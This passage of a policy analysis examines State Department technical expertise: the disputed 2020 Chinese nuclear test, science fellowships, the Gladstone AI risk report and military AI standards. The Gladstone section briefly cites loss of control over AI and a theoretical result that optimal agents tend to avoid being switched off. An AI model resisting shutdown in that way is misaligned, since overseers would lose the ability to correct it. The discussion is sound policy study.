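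DiNanno gave no evidence in the speech. Eleven days later, Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw supplied some at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. A seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* quotes him as saying there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". In Geneva on February 23, Yeaw called it a "probable explosion", the Star Tribune reported. He based this on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes.

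Yeaw is a former intelligence analyst with a doctorate in nuclear engineering, according to Arise News' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*.

#### The response of the monitoring organization

The CTBTO, the test-ban treaty's organization in Vienna, runs the network that includes the Makanchi station. Its head answered DiNanno the same day. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, Floyd (2026) said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that later analysis had not changed this. On February 17, Floyd (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 GMT. The network can identify tests of about 500 tons or more, and these events were far below that. He said the data alone could not establish their cause.

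The second statement is more careful than the first, and the organization hasn't explained the change. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) notes that the second statement came out on the day Yeaw spoke and raises the possibility that Washington and Vienna had been in touch. Meanwhile, China's ambassador in Vienna had said that the first statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It didn't, because a network that can't reliably identify a 100-ton explosion can't rule one out.

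#### The seismologists

NORSAR, the same Norwegian institute that had studied the Soviet yields, found the signal independently. Liang quotes its conclusion that it "cannot confirm or refute the allegation". The signal had strong compressional waves and weak shear waves, as explosions tend to produce because they push outward in all directions. But small earthquakes can show the same pattern, particularly when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR also could not locate the source precisely with a single station.

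In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the site's northern tunnels from March 26 and June 25, 2020, and saw no significant change. They stressed that a test could have taken place elsewhere on the site, or in a tunnel without leaving visible traces.

Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reanalyzed the network's data for June 21 to 23 by comparing them with the waveforms of earlier events nearby. This method can pick out signals too faint for the standard detector. The network's reviewed bulletin listed one event in the region over those three days, at magnitude 3.87, which Kitov thought was too strong to be the alleged test. His method found 30 events, 12 of them on June 22. Most fell within the same nine hours of the day and in places with a history of such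 activity, which suggests mines and other industry. Analysts had not yet reviewed these automatic detections. The results don't show what happened at 9:18, but they do show that small tremors are common in the area, so a single tremor is weak evidence of a bomb.

#### How large the explosion would have been

According to Osugi, NORSAR estimated a yield of 3 to 15 tons if the signal came from an explosion in close contact with rock. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (Rombach, 2026) gives the State Department's estimate as about 10 tons. Both estimates are well below "hundreds of tons", so the accusation depends on decoupling.

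Liang reports that a National Academies committee in 2012 expected decoupling in hard rock to reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. Applying those factors to NORSAR's range gives a true yield of 60 to 600 tons. In salt the factor can reach 70. Rodgers and Bermudez think Lop Nur suits decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, but Liang points out that China conducted its known tests there in granite and other rock. Kitov gives a factor of only 5 to 10 for long, tunnel-like cavities, which would mean 15 to 150 tons. He also warns that gas from a bomb in hard rock can leak through cracks and reveal the test, though nobody has announced finding any.

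DiNanno's figure is therefore possible. But the calculation assumes that there was an explosion, so the result can't be evidence that there was one. Rombach overlooks this when he argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons "strongly suggests" a nuclear test because the chemical explosions that countries legally use in weapons research are smaller. He gets that yield by assuming that China decoupled the blast, which is part of what he is trying to establish.

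It is also unclear what caused the two signals. Rombach suggests that the bomb caused the first and the collapse of its cavity the second, but Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* notes that such pairs can also be ordinary earthquakes. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, the seismologist Steven Gibbons examined the trace that Yeaw released and saw a signal about 10 seconds before the one that American officials had lined up with earthquakes for comparison. If the officials took the later signal for the bomb, the other signal can't have come 12 seconds after it. Floyd's coordinates also put the two events about 60 kilometers apart, although the locations are too rough to be strong evidence.

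#### What the department may know

Officials may have better evidence than they have released. In a CNN report carried by KEYT, sources described the 2020 test as part of what US intelligence believed about China's program. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether there was evidence beyond the seismic reading. *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) reports that he said in Geneva he believed "more will be coming". Six months later, Rombach, who takes the accusation seriously, still judged the public evidence inconclusive and thought Washington could help by releasing more.

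American research may eventually help too. On September 30, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connected the experiment with the kind of testing China is accused of. Scientists could compare recordings of a known decoupled blast with the 2020 signal, but the rock in Nevada differs from the rock at Lop Nur, and the Soviet dispute showed how much such differences matter.

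An inspection in 2020 could have settled more than any of this can now. Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, reminded the Geneva conference that the treaty provides for inspections and formal requests for explanation in such cases, but only once it is in force. China could have allowed visits or nearby seismic stations anyway, but according to the Star Tribune, Yeaw said it had refused to allow stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own site.

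Yeaw's February 17 statement was too confident given the public evidence, and "probable explosion" is about the most that evidence supports. In 1997 the CIA mistook a small earthquake for a Russian nuclear test, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026). DiNanno also had a policy to defend. In October 2025 President Trump had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno introduced the accusation as an explanation of what Trump had meant.

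### Who had the answer and who listened

| Case | Experts who were right | Access to raw data | What leaders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet yields | Seismologists outside the arms control agency, some in government | Good seismic records; Soviet yields secret until the late 1980s | Kept the charge for years |
| Yellow rain | Army and British laboratories, university biologists | Few samples; many interview records secret | Never withdrew the charge |
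| Aluminum tubes | Energy Department specialists, backed by State's own analysts | Good inside the government, poor outside | Cut other weak claims and kept this one |
| Chinese test | Not yet known | One good seismic record; any other intelligence is secret | Made the charge themselves; no dissent is public |

In the three older cases, the people who knew the subject best worked outside the State Department. This favors borrowing experts over hiring them, because no plausible hiring program would have given the department its own centrifuge engineers, mantle seismologists and bee specialists in the years it needed them.

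But other outside experts were wrong, including Mirocha, a real specialist in mold toxins, and the Army's analysts, who were supposed to know rockets. The department got the right answer about the tubes because a small group of its own analysts could judge which outside experts to believe. Those analysts are the best evidence in these cases for having in-house expertise. They didn't need to be centrifuge engineers, because their skill lay mostly in questioning specialists.

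The experts still failed to persuade officials. Powell's own staff had given him the correct answer in writing before he spoke. ACDA had Evernden's report in 1977. The team in Thailand told its superiors that it could not confirm the attacks. In each case, officials had already committed themselves to a position, or were about to, and the technical advice made that position harder to defend. Experts without influence could improve the historical record but could not change the decision, so a shortage of experts does not explain any of these failures.

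This partly shows that structure matters more than the number of experts. The intelligence bureau could dissent in 2002 because it reported to the Secretary and not to the officials who wanted the tubes to be centrifuge parts. But a reorganization probably would not have made Powell drop the claim. He heard directly from his analysts and took their advice on most points, but on the tubes the CIA director told him the opposite, and the president had decided on a policy. ACDA, which was as independent as an arms control body is ever likely to be, did not stop the charge against the Soviet Union either.

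Access to data mattered, though none of the three positions emphasizes it. Outsiders such as Sykes could check and challenge the government's estimates of Soviet yields without permission because the seismic records were open to universities, thanks partly to the worldwide network that the Pentagon had built after 1959. Outsiders could not check the government's claims about the tubes until it was nearly too late, because the details were classified and the experts who disagreed worked for the government. The Chinese case falls between the two. Within days of Yeaw's talk, seismologists in several countries were publicly debating his evidence, but they can't assess intelligence that they haven't seen.

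Some disputes depend on what a treaty means, so better data and better experts would not settle them either. Paula DeSutter, who ran the verification bureau from 2002 to 2009, gave an example in The Foreign Service Journal (2009). In 1990 the United States discovered Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, which a 1987 treaty barred the Soviet Union from possessing, in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. American officials examined the missiles and found that each had a connecting section that would let it carry a nuclear warhead. This finding could not settle whether Moscow had broken the treaty, because that depended on whether it still "possessed" missiles that it said it had given away.

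Four cases can't show how often experts improve the department's judgment. They are famous because something went wrong or because people still argue about them, and they leave out any bad accusations that experts quietly stopped. Powell's analysts seem to have done some good even in a famous failure, since his team removed or changed 28 claims.

The selection also makes American officials look too eager to accuse, when some of their disputed charges were right. In the 1980s they said a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk broke the treaty limiting missile defenses, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted it. They also said an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 came from a military laboratory. Meselson, who was right about the bees, thought for years that the Soviet story of tainted meat was plausible. He changed his mind after leading an investigation there in the 1990s, which traced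 the deaths to a plume from the laboratory.

All four cases begin with an accusation, so they leave out violations that the United States missed or badly underestimated. The Soviet Union ran an enormous germ weapons program for almost two decades after it signed the treaty banning such weapons. American officials suspected a program, but they learned how big it was mainly from scientists who defected.

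## Whether science fellowships build lasting expertise

The State Department's analysts were right about Iraq's aluminum tubes because they knew which specialists to believe. Science fellowships are a cheap way to find more people who can make that judgment. A scientist comes to the department for a year or two, learns how it works and may then take a permanent job there. The department has hosted hundreds of fellows, but available figures suggest that only a few dozen former fellows work there at any one time.

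### How the programs work

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs the largest science fellowship program. It began in 1973 with seven fellows in Congress and later spread to federal agencies. Many of its fellows have recently finished a doctorate. The Jefferson Science Fellowships, which date from 2003, are for senior professors. Scientific societies such as the American Institute of Physics (AIP) sponsor their own fellows, and the State Department can also borrow individual scientists by agreement with their employers. The fellowship terms below come mainly from the State Department's *AAAS Science & Technology Policy Fellowship Program*, the National Academies' *Jefferson Science Fellowships* and the State Department's *Jefferson Science Fellowship Program*.

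| Route | Who is eligible | Length | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS fellowship | US citizens with a doctorate, or with a master's in engineering and three years' experience | One year, usually renewable for a second | Normally the host agency |
| Jefferson fellowship | US citizens with tenure or similar rank at an American university | One year | The university pays the salary; the department pays up to about $55,000 in living costs |
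| Society fellowship | Members of the sponsoring society | One year | The society |
| Temporary assignment | Staff of universities, laboratories and other agencies | A few months to several years | The two employers negotiate |

Fellows' access to information depends on the security clearance their host office requires. They advise on policy, join meetings with other agencies and write speeches and talking points. The published terms don't mention any power to approve a policy or sign for the department. At the US Agency for International Development (USAID), AAAS fellows were formally employees of a contractor, and contractors' employees can draft government decisions but not make them. A fellow's advice therefore takes effect only if a permanent official reads it and agrees.

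Offices choose their own fellows. Jefferson finalists had interviews with several bureaus, and a placement went ahead if both sides wanted it. This is a good way to avoid unhappy fellows, but an office that doesn't realize it is missing something technical is unlikely to ask for a scientist.

### How many stay

Between 1980 and 2023, more than 900 scientists and engineers served at the department through five fellowship programs, according to India Education Diary's *Secretary Blinken Delivers Remarks to Celebrate 50th Anniversary* (2023). The best figures on how many stayed are older and come from the adviser's office, which told the National Research Council's 2015 committee that about 30 doctoral-level scientists and engineers entered the department each year through fellowships, and that about 70 former fellows had taken jobs there over three decades.

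Seventy hires in 30 years is about 2.3 a year. If each person stayed for ten years, about 23 former fellows would be in post at any time. (Elsewhere the committee's report says that the 70 were all AAAS fellows and that the period was 25 years, which would make it 2.8 hires a year and 28 people in post.)

In 2014 the department was hosting roughly 40 temporary fellows, including 30 from AAAS and up to a dozen Jefferson professors. That was between one and two for every former fellow with a permanent job, and the temporary fellows would probably be gone within two years.

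The same figures suggest that the department keeps roughly one in six AAAS fellows. If most fellows renew for a second year, having 30 at the department at a time means about 15 arrive each year. Nearly all the hires should come from those 15, because Jefferson professors are supposed to return to their universities.

This calculation depends on some uncertain assumptions. It spreads the hires evenly over the whole period, but the number of fellows probably grew, so more of the 70 may still have been there in 2014 than the calculation suggests. The ten-year stay is a guess. With a five-year stay, the number in post falls to between 12 and 14, and with a twenty-year stay it rises to between 47 and 56. The calculation also assumes that everyone who stays remains an expert, though a chemist who has spent nine years on trade talks may no longer know much about current chemistry. Some of these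 people would also have joined the department without a fellowship.

Twenty-three people would probably be less than a tenth of the "several hundred" civil servants whom the committee thought technically capable. But a few of the former fellows held senior posts in 2014, including the Science and Technology Adviser, the assistant secretary for the science and environment bureau, one of that bureau's deputies, and the deputy director of the department's training institute. None of these posts was in arms control.

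The department would build more lasting expertise by hiring more of its fellows than by hosting more of them. If it kept one in three AAAS fellows, it would hire five a year, and if each stayed ten years, it would eventually have about 50 in post without adding any fellowships. The committee found that offices often wanted to hire their fellows, but federal hiring rules made this difficult.

### What the evaluations measured

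The Jefferson program had regular evaluations, which the National Research Council's committee called positive without explaining what they measured. Fellows promised to remain available for five years after going home, and by 2015 more than 90 people had been through the program. But the committee found that most of them had little further contact with the department, and some were disappointed that nobody called. Among the exceptions were a professor who advised on the response to Ebola in 2014 and another who spent one to three months at the Moscow embassy in several years, working on infectious diseases.

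The committee thought officials were too busy with their inboxes to stay in touch, and it asked for new ways to use former fellows. In the program's most recent call for applicants, the five-year promise is now only a statement that fellows "may be asked to remain available".

The AAAS program at the department had no in-depth evaluation. The committee relied on informal feedback, which showed "deep satisfaction", and recommended a proper study that might justify expanding the program. No such study appears to be public.

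USAID monitored its AAAS fellows more closely. It hosted 133 of them between 2018 and 2022. The *USAID STPF Final Report*, by the contractor All Native Managed Services, describes how the company and AAAS checked on them. Once a year, a program manager met each fellow's supervisor alone, then both together, then the fellow alone, so that each could raise problems privately. Supervisors also rated statements such as "The fellow's scientific input is evident in office work" on a five-point scale. The feedback was very good, but the contractor that wrote the report also employed the fellows, and good ratings from supervisors don't show whether fellows changed any decisions.

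The State Department could learn more about the effect of fellowships from the way it matches fellows with offices. Each year some offices interview candidates but don't get a fellow. An evaluator could compare technical papers from those offices with papers from offices that did, and check a few years later which group contained more mistakes. The comparison would be imperfect, since the more attractive offices may also be the better ones, but it would be more informative than a satisfaction survey.

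### The programs in 2025 and 2026

The Jefferson program seems to have stopped. The National Academies chose nine fellows for 2024–25, according to the University of Texas at San Antonio (UTSA 2024). The National Academies (2024) then invited applications for the next class, at both the State Department and USAID, with an October 2024 deadline. That December, USAID's *Determination to Restrict Eligibility for Jefferson Science Fellowship* (2024) announced a plan to spend up to $4.5 million over five years to keep the program running, starting in March 2025, but by then the Trump administration was dismantling USAID.

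Soon afterward, the 2025 reorganization plan eliminated the Science and Technology Adviser's office, which managed the State Department's side of the fellowship program. In May 2026 the National Academies listed the Jefferson fellowships as "Not accepting applications". It is unclear whether the professors who applied in 2024 ever started work.

The AAAS program continues at the State Department, which AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* (2026) lists as a host agency for 2026–27. On its own page, the department invites applicants in 18 subjects, including AI and nuclear security but not treaty verification. In August 2025, a member of a new science and technology office at the department promoted the fellowship to young scientists, according to Meridian International Center's *Shaping Tomorrow's Science Diplomats* (2025).

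The program has probably shrunk, however. The 2025–26 class had 148 fellows, 102 of them in the executive branch, according to AAAS (2026). In 2020 the State Department put the total at more than 280. AAAS and the State Department may count second-year fellows differently, and the class size changes during the first months as clearances come through. The number of fellows at the State Department is not public.

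It is unclear how many fellows at the State Department have AI training. The 2025–26 class included six members of a special group of AI experts, and AAAS placed all six in Congress. For 2026–27 it advertised another AI group for the legislative branch, according to Vanderbilt's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025). A separate program put 15 technologists in congressional offices in 2026, some of them to advise on AI and export controls (TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026)). Some of the 102 executive branch fellows may well know a lot about AI, and a few of those may be at the State Department. But the programs that specifically recruit AI specialists have been sending them to Congress. Money may be one reason, because outside sponsors usually pay for congressional fellows, while an agency normally has to fund its own.

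The status of the society fellowships is unclear. The adviser's office set them up in 2001, and George Atkinson, the second adviser, first came to the department as AIP's fellow. AIP credits him as the main force behind the Jefferson program. His work is an encouraging example of what one fellow can do, even though the program appears to have closed.

### Turnover and unsuitable assignments

Fellows leave just as they become useful, a complaint specialists also make about Foreign Service officers. Sometimes another part of the government benefits. Devavani Chatterjea, a State Department fellow from 2021 to 2023, went on to a White House post on chemical safety, according to AAAS's *Fellowship Focus* (2023).

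Turnover has an advantage in AI, because a researcher who was training models last summer will probably know more about current ones than a civil servant who left a laboratory in 2018. The advantage is smaller in treaty verification, where methods change slowly.

The department can get longer service from its fellows by making it a condition of funding. In October 2026 it renewed the Pickering, Rangel and Payne fellowships, which help pay for the graduate education of future Foreign Service officers. Deputy Secretary Landau (2026) wrote in *A New Chapter of American Statecraft*, "Our investment is tied to service." The science fellowships have no such condition, and AAAS fellows don't commit to staying or receive a guarantee of a job at the department.

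Another complaint is that fellows end up doing general work. Jefferson program applicants had good reason to expect this, since they had to write a briefing memo on a scientific topic outside their own field and explain how they would cope if their duties changed completely. These requirements fairly test whether a professor can question specialists in an unfamiliar subject, which is the skill the department most needs. They are less useful to an office that wants someone who already knows a particular technology, such as centrifuges.

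Even an exact count of science fellows would overstate the department's technical expertise, because some of them are social scientists. One of the nine Jefferson fellows for 2024–25 was a political scientist who studies women in politics, and she was assigned to work on labor and human rights. An AAAS fellow at the department in 2025 was an anthropologist who showed visitors around its museum of diplomacy. Both may have been excellent choices for those offices, but neither would help the department judge a seismic signal or an AI company's safety tests.

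### Clearances

A Jefferson fellow's security clearance could take two to 12 months. The program told fellows of their placements in February and expected them to start in mid-August. A clearance that took the full 12 months would delay a professor's arrival until the following February, halfway through the academic year for which her university had released her. At USAID, some AAAS fellows were still waiting for Secret clearances shortly before the contract ended in January 2022.

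Clearance delays do the most harm in weapons work, where the evidence that needs checking is often secret. Laboratory scientists on temporary assignment are a better choice than fellows for that work, because many of them already hold clearances. Much of the evidence on AI is public, including the safety reports that companies publish with their models. A fellow could start reading those reports on her first day, if the host office let her begin work without a clearance.

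### Who pays the fellows

Private money has long supported these programs. Foundations helped launch the Jefferson fellowships, and the Moore Foundation is among the sponsors of the 2025–26 AAAS class. This was fairly harmless when fellows worked on crops or infectious diseases. It is more awkward in AI, where some donors build the technology and others have strong views on how governments should regulate it.

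Politico reported in 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for the first group of AAAS fellows working on AI in Congress. It also reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed AI fellows in several agencies, including the State Department, with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy wanted governments to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

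Defenders of these programs reply that donors don't pick the fellows or direct their work. They can also argue that donors disagree with one another, and that a department with no AI specialists would depend even more on AI companies. These are good points, and there is no public evidence that a privately funded fellow has slanted advice at the State Department. But donors decide which subjects get fellows, and a fellow whose post ends in a year may hope to work for one of them. Such a fellow can explain how a model works, but the department shouldn't rely on her alone to judge whether a donor's model is safe.

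The department could pay for fellows itself at little cost. Its 2027 budget request works out to about $290,000 per new civil service position, enough to cover the living costs of five Jefferson professors. But their universities would still pay their salaries, and AI companies fund research at many universities, so an official who wanted independent advice would have to ask each professor where her laboratory's funding comes from.

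## How the department has handled claims about AI

Since 2022 the State Department has paid a company to assess AI risk, asked a board of outside advisers for a second study, and made several claims about what AI can do. Its own staff rarely seem to have supplied the technical judgment.

### The Gladstone report

In 2021 Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who had founded an AI start-up, began briefing US officials on the dangers of more powerful models. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*, officials at many of the early briefings agreed that the risks were significant but thought another office should deal with them. Late that year the brothers found an office that would, the department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which already worked on nuclear, chemical and biological dangers.

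In October 2022, after briefings from the brothers' company, Gladstone AI, the bureau invited bids for a study to help it decide whether to monitor AI as well. Gladstone, which had four people, won. The contract was worth $250,000, less than the department now budgets for one new civil service post.

The bureau sought an assessment early, since ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November 2022. But it bought the assessment from the people who had persuaded it that it needed one. Gladstone earned its money by briefing officials on AI, and its plan recommended that the government invest heavily in educating them. Someone else should therefore have checked the work, although the advice could still be right and few people outside the AI companies were studying the subject then.

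#### What Gladstone did

In *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) describe 13 months of work and conversations with more than 200 people in the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud companies, AI safety groups and the leading AI laboratories. They concluded that the two main dangers of AI were that people could use it as a weapon or to build one, and that its developers could lose control of it. In the worst case, they wrote, it could be an "extinction-level threat to the human species".

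Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media, in *Avoiding extinction*, that the team had sought out skeptics as well as worried researchers. The team also held workshops where government specialists in weapons of mass destruction looked for faults in its analysis and recommendations.

Interviews are a good way to learn whether laboratory employees think their employers neglect security, but finding out whether a model can help someone make a virus takes experiments.

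An official could easily misuse some of this material. Gladstone asked experts at the laboratories for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024, and their estimates ranged from 4 to 20 percent, according to Egan's *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene*. No such incident happened that year, but this is weak evidence against the estimates, since an event with a 20 percent chance fails to happen four times out of five. Gladstone acknowledged that the estimates were informal and probably biased, so a diplomat who quoted "20 percent" to a foreign government as a finding would be misrepresenting it.

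The executive summary also relies heavily on the companies. Of its 14 references, 11 are statements by AI companies and their leaders or news stories about them. Two are earlier work by Gladstone for the same project. The last is a theoretical paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who proved that in certain simplified environments the best strategy for most goals is to keep options open, which usually includes not being switched off. The proof concerns ideal decision-makers, so researchers have to test models to find out whether training produces ones that behave this way.

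Companies' warnings about AI deserve some weight, because a company that calls its own product dangerous is acting against its obvious interest. But such warnings can also help a company, since investors may hear "dangerous" as "powerful" and strict licensing would hurt small competitors more than large ones. The department needed someone who could tell which warnings were based on test results and which on an executive's opinion.

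#### The limit on computing power

Gladstone's most radical proposal was to make it a crime to train an AI model with more than a set amount of computing power. A new federal agency would set the limit, perhaps just above what companies had used to train GPT-4 and Gemini, the leading models of the time. Developers would need the agency's permission to train and release models above a second, lower limit. Gladstone also wanted the government to consider banning companies and others from publishing the weights of powerful models, the numbers needed to run them.

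Harris and colleagues based the limits on "breakout" time, an idea the nonproliferation bureau knew from nuclear diplomacy, where it means the time a country would need to produce enough material for one bomb. For AI, they defined it as the time someone starting from scratch would need to train a model equal to the best in existence. They gave the example of a regime that kept this time at 18 months for a model like GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions.

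The basic arithmetic is simple:

T = C / (N × s)

Here T is the training time in seconds, C is the number of operations training requires, N is the number of chips, and s is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second. Outside researchers have estimated C for GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵. A leading AI chip of 2023 performed roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and 18 months is about 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds. On these figures, N is a little over 1,000 chips, so an agency that wanted 18 months' warning would have to prevent, or at least notice, any unlicensed cluster larger than that.

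But C keeps falling as researchers find better training methods. If it fell by two-thirds in a year, the same 1,000 chips could do the job in six months. Gladstone admitted that better algorithms might eventually make controls on computing power impractical. It suggested that the agency explore blocking the publication of efficiency research, but conceded that this might not be feasible. An officer who had never trained a model could still question the plan by asking how fast Gladstone expected C to fall, and how the 18 months would change if it fell twice as fast.

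#### Critics, and the missing assessment

Greg Allen, an AI policy specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw large training runs. He had seen only a summary of the proposal. He pointed out that US policy used computing thresholds to trigger reporting requirements, not bans, and wondered whether developers of open models would move to Europe. These objections concern politics and the reach of American law, not whether Gladstone was right about the danger.

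Allen has been right about the ban so far. But in June 2026 the White House asked companies to submit new models for 30 days of cybersecurity testing and briefly barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models. These steps are closer to the control over releases that Gladstone wanted than most people expected in 2024.

Other criticism concerned motives. The third author, Mark Beall, had left Gladstone to start a super PAC, a group that raises money to influence elections, and it launched the day Gladstone published its report. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* described this as strange for what looked like a nonpolitical report, though Beall stressed that the group was bipartisan. An official review could have addressed the suspicion raised by the timing.

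Gladstone delivered its 247-page report on February 26, 2024, with a disclaimer on the first page that the views were not the department's. An official told Egan the same thing. Harris and colleagues wrote that some of their recommendations "may be flawed" and that subject-matter experts should vet them, but no such review is public. The department had bought the report to decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitored. It did not answer when TIME asked whether it had decided to do so.

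The workshops were the closest thing to a check on these claims. The weapons specialists who attended could judge whether help with a pathogen would matter to a terrorist, but they were less able to judge whether a model might escape control or whether the breakout calculation was sound. Their conclusions are not public either.

The bureau's later spending gives a small hint of what it believed. *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development*, its 2024 call for proposals, offered $2 million for projects to protect AI research from theft and intrusion. Theft was one of Gladstone's main worries. The State Department call for $4 million of work on AI models of molecules had a deadline of November 2024, before the merger, so it came from the same bureau. Neither call dealt with loss of control. The bureau may have doubted that danger, or it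 may have just funded the problems it already knew how to handle.

### The advisory board

The department gave a related question to its International Security Advisory Board (ISAB) in the same month that the nonproliferation bureau invited bids. The board consists of outside experts who advise the Secretary through the under secretary for arms control. The Biden administration revived it after a dormant period, according to a press release from Harvard's Belfer Center.

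ExecutiveGov's *Bonnie Jenkins Announces Members of International Security Advisory Board* (2022) reported that the under secretary named 22 members. They included Daniel Byman, a terrorism scholar at Georgetown; Jeffrey Lewis, who studies nuclear programs at the Middlebury Institute; Paul Walker of the Arms Control Association; Ian Simon, a government adviser on pandemics; and Eric Rosenbach, a cyber policy specialist at Harvard. These five knew a lot about weapons and security policy, but none built AI models for a living.

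In a report finished in October 2023, the board said AI could help the United States detect hostile nuclear programs earlier but was "likely to lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons development", according to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023).

The board's finding is close to what Gladstone concluded about weapons. The board was not selling briefings, so its agreement adds some support, though both groups may have heard from the same experts. But "lower barriers" is a vague claim, and a diplomat who wanted to use it would have to ask whose barriers are lower. A model that saves a trained chemist a week in the library is a much smaller problem than one that can guide an amateur through the steps where amateurs usually fail.

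The department could have asked the board to examine Gladstone's report, which arrived about three months after the board published its own. There is no public sign that it did. The board's members could have critiqued the sections on weapons well, but they would have needed outside AI researchers to assess the material on loss of control.

It may now be too late to ask the members of the International Security Advisory Board. The department renewed the board's charter for two years in 2023, according to its *Renewal of International Security Advisory Board Charter*. The board was still issuing reports in November 2024, but a former member's biography on the website of LCWINS, a group for women in national security, lists her service as 2022 to 2025. It is unclear whether the second Trump administration renewed the charter, replaced the members or let the board lapse.

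Bloomberg Law found in *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* that the administration closed about 160 expert committees across the government in fiscal year 2025, roughly four times the usual number. One was a State Department council on overseas schools that the responsible office had wanted to keep. Other boards still formally existed but had no members. The International Security Advisory Board (ISAB) was a part-time body even with a full membership, and an older charter provided for about one meeting a quarter.

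### The declaration on military AI

In February 2023, the department's arms control bureau published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The Washington Times (2023) called it a proposed arms control agreement, but the department described it as a set of "non-legally binding guidelines" on good practice. The Pentagon had already written most of the technical content.

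Even the declaration's definition of AI is nearly the same as the Pentagon's. *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a note in a law journal, takes its definition from the declaration and then cites the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy. The strategy and the declaration both define AI by the human tasks machines can perform, and they give the same first four examples in the same order. The table compares the declaration with earlier Pentagon policy.

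| Subject | Earlier Pentagon policy | Political Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Take deliberate steps to minimize it (2020 ethical principles) | Take proactive steps to minimize it |
| Records | Methods, data sources and documentation that the military can audit (2020) | The same |
| Testing | Test safety, security and effectiveness for defined uses throughout a system's life (2020) | The same, with extra checks on systems that keep learning |
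| Shutdown | Be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways (2020) | The same |
| Senior review | Senior officials approve most new autonomous weapons (directive updated in January 2023) | Senior officials oversee the riskiest uses |
| Nuclear weapons | People take part in every action critical to a decision on use (2022 nuclear review) | The same in February 2023, dropped from the revised text that November |

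Borrowing from the Pentagon had advantages. Its engineers had tried to build systems to these standards, and American diplomats could promise that US forces would follow them because they already had orders to. More than 50 governments eventually endorsed the declaration, though China and Russia did not.

The drawback was that the standards came from an organization that buys and uses the weapons. The declaration calls for "rigorous" testing but leaves each military to decide what that means. If a drone's software keeps learning after the army has approved it, for example, someone has to decide how much it can change before it needs a new test. The declaration sensibly calls on governments to watch for safety features getting worse, but gives no measure of how much worse is too much. It also doesn't require governments to share test results, so the State Department has no data to verify a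 government's claim that its drones comply.

The department consulted people outside the Pentagon. In October 2023 Mallory Stewart, who ran the arms control bureau, met private-sector AI specialists in San Francisco at a closed discussion hosted by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST (2023)). The revised declaration came out about two weeks later, but there is no evidence that the companies influenced it. The following year, the department's verification fund invited proposals for practical tools to carry out the declaration. The request was reasonable, and it suggests that the department had promoted standards before it knew how another country would apply them.

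### An AI system to verify the biological weapons ban

On September 23, 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised diplomats in Geneva because in 2001 the United States had rejected a draft agreement to add verification to the treaty.

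The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a specialist with 29 years' experience of the treaty's meetings, gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject. Neither the White House nor the State Department issued a paper explaining it. According to a rumor in Geneva, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had pressed for the passage late in the drafting. If so, the department may have had little chance to check the idea before the president announced it.

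#### How such a system could work

Some specialists were hopeful that software could help analysts use the reports that the treaty's members are supposed to submit each year on their high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual disease outbreaks. Many members don't submit them, and the reports that do arrive come in several languages and often go unread. Software could translate them and compare them with scientific papers, patents and trade records. An analyst could then see, for example, that a laboratory had declared work on cattle vaccines but its staff had published nothing on cattle and its parent company kept buying equipment for making fine powders.

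Finding a hidden weapons program among thousands of innocent laboratories is much harder. Suppose an AI system examines 10,000 laboratories, 10 of which secretly work on weapons. An excellent system might catch nine of the 10 and wrongly flag only 1 percent of the other 9,990, or about 100 laboratories. It would then flag about 109 laboratories in total, more than nine out of ten of them wrongly.

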